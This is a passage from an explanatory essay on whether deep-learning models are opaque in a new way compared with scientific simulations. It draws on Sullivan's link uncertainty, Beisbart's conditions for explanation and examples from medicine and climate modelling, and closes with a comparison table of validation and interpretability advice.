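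Boge calls this danger the "Actually Smart Hans" problem. He has no real case of it, and physicists have coped with surprises before. The muon, a heavier relative of the electron, was so unexpected that Isidor Rabi asked, "Who ordered that?" But physicists could at least measure its mass and charge, which gave them something definite to explain.

### Is the link to the world the real obstacle?

Sullivan argues that when scientists fail to gain understanding from a network, the main reason is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to its target, rather than opacity. Sullivan defends this position in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, in an exchange with Michael Tamir and Elay Shech.

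A program that draws a subway map has to get the connections between stations right, but passengers don't care how it calculates them. Sullivan uses the term "implementation opacity" for ignorance of such details. Tamir and Shech agree that some details matter no more than the colour of the ink, but they think others, such as the connections on the map, belong in a separate category because they can affect what the model shows. Sullivan replies that whether a detail matters always depends on what a person wants to understand. Even the programming language matters to someone studying why programs crash.

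Tamir and Shech also divide link uncertainty into two kinds. Researchers may be unsure whether a model and its data represent the right thing, or whether empirical evidence supports the connection. Sullivan largely accepts this and gives a medical example of the first kind. A network accurately predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, and rated patients with asthma as low-risk. Their risk was low because of the treatment hospitals already gave them. The pattern was real, but a doctor who used it to decide who needed treatment could have made a fatal mistake.

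This example also shows why what-opacity can matter. Doctors needed to know how the network treated asthma to notice the problem, but they could have learned this without understanding its weights, by comparing its predictions for patients with and without the condition. Sullivan accepts that knowing which features a model relies on can be important, because it helps researchers reduce link uncertainty. She and Boge both think that scientists can ignore much of how a network calculates. But Sullivan believes that researchers generally know enough about a model's main decision points, while Boge worries about discoveries where they don't.

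Tamir and Shech suggest that machine learning helps people understand only the relationships between features in the data, and that they should not expect it to explain causes. Sullivan finds this too restrictive, because scientists use relationships in data to learn about something beyond the data. She says that most networks provide how-possibly explanations, which suggest a cause that might be at work, and further research must establish whether it is. The geophysicists did much the same with aftershocks.

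### When does a network explain anything?

Strong evidence for a link may still leave scientists without an explanation. In 2025, Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, examined a simple situation in which scientists have trained a network successfully and used it to predict an event, but have not studied how it works. He tries to avoid relying on any single theory of explanation, and arrives at five conditions for understanding why the event happened:

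1. There is an explanation, meaning an argument that leads to the event and contains something like a law, a cause or a mechanism.
2. The explanation is correct, at least in its main points.
3. The scientists accept it.
4. They have good reasons to accept it.
5. They can reason with it, for example about what would have happened in slightly different circumstances.

In the spring example, someone who uses the simulation can argue that the mass started at 1 metre, that the spring pulls it back in proportion to its displacement, that friction slows it, and that it must therefore be at a certain place. Someone who uses the network can argue only that the mass started at 1 metre and that the network's formula correctly predicts later positions, so the mass must be at a certain place. The network's prediction may be just as accurate, but the argument contains no law that anyone recognises. Someone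 using the network also cannot find out from it what more friction would do, because friction is not one of the inputs.

Beisbart argues that users of a network typically do not know whether it contains an explanation, though he does not deny that it could. He discusses an apparent exception in which Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of planets and recovered Newton's law of gravitation. But they had designed the network around forces between pairs of bodies and built in two of Newton's other laws. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out". When Vafa and colleagues tested a network that was trained on orbits but lacked this structure, their search for a formula produced nonsense.

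Beisbart also disagrees with Sullivan that link uncertainty is the main obstacle to understanding. He thinks the main obstacle is that scientists lack a description of what the network does with its information about the target. A model called Deep Patient predicts diseases from health records. Doctors could have excellent evidence that its predictions are accurate, which would reduce link uncertainty, and still not know why a particular patient is ill. Beisbart does not blame opacity in Humphreys's sense either, since nobody can follow every step of a weather simulation, yet its makers know that it contains laws of fluid motion.

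That is close to what-opacity, and it gives the new-kind view its best argument about understanding. However, simulations do not automatically have an advantage here. The imaginary climate model whose errors cancelled contained plenty of physics, but its explanation of why the Earth reflects 30 percent of its sunlight would have been partly false. Its users would have failed Beisbart's second condition, whereas a network's users often do not know whether they meet the first.

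Scientists can learn more from a network if they investigate it instead of just running it. Beisbart describes a study in which Benedikt Knüsel and Christoph Baumberger used a data-driven model, though not a deep network, to predict the Earth's temperature from factors that warm or cool the planet. The model reproduced the observed warming only when they included human influences, which suggests that those influences are a cause of the warming. But the inference works only if the input they change does not also stand in for a cause the model leaves out, and researchers need to know a lot about the climate to judge that. The same test could mislead someone who tried it on the ACE2 emulators, which seemed to rely too heavily on the steady rise of carbon dioxide.

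### What each view recommends

The practical advice differs less for trust than for understanding. Whether networks are opaque in a new way or only more opaque than simulations, forecasters can rely on them in situations where they have tested them thoroughly, but should not rely on them in very different situations without further evidence. Supporters of either view could accept Doboszewski and Elder's conditions.

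The views differ more about the value of interpretability research. On the degree view, such research is another way to find faults, so it becomes less urgent once a network has passed enough other tests. On the new-kind view, it may also supply a list of what the model might be responding to, which simulation modellers usually have from the start. It would therefore be worth doing even for a network that never made a mistake.

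Which view is right affects the choice between a neural network and a simulation. On both views, scientists predicting tomorrow's temperature should use whichever method has the better record at an acceptable cost. If they want to know why the temperature will rise, or what would happen in a climate that nobody has observed, they have a stronger reason to choose a simulation if deep learning is opaque in a new way. That reason is weaker if much of the simulation consists of numbers fitted to data. Scientists don't always have to choose, since ECMWF and NOAA already run both kinds of weather model and combine or compare the results.

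| | Degree view | New-kind view | Both views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Use the same checks as for simulations, and more of them | Also test which features the network depends on, and be more careful in new conditions | Test on data and conditions kept out of training, and compare with independent methods |
| Interpretability research | Useful for finding faults, less urgent once other tests go well | Needed to find out what the network has learned, even if it predicts well | Test any proposed interpretation, and treat surprising findings as hypotheses |
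| Simulation or network | Choose by accuracy, cost and record | Prefer a simulation with well-understood parts for explanation and for untested conditions | Use networks for prediction where tests are plentiful, and run both where possible |
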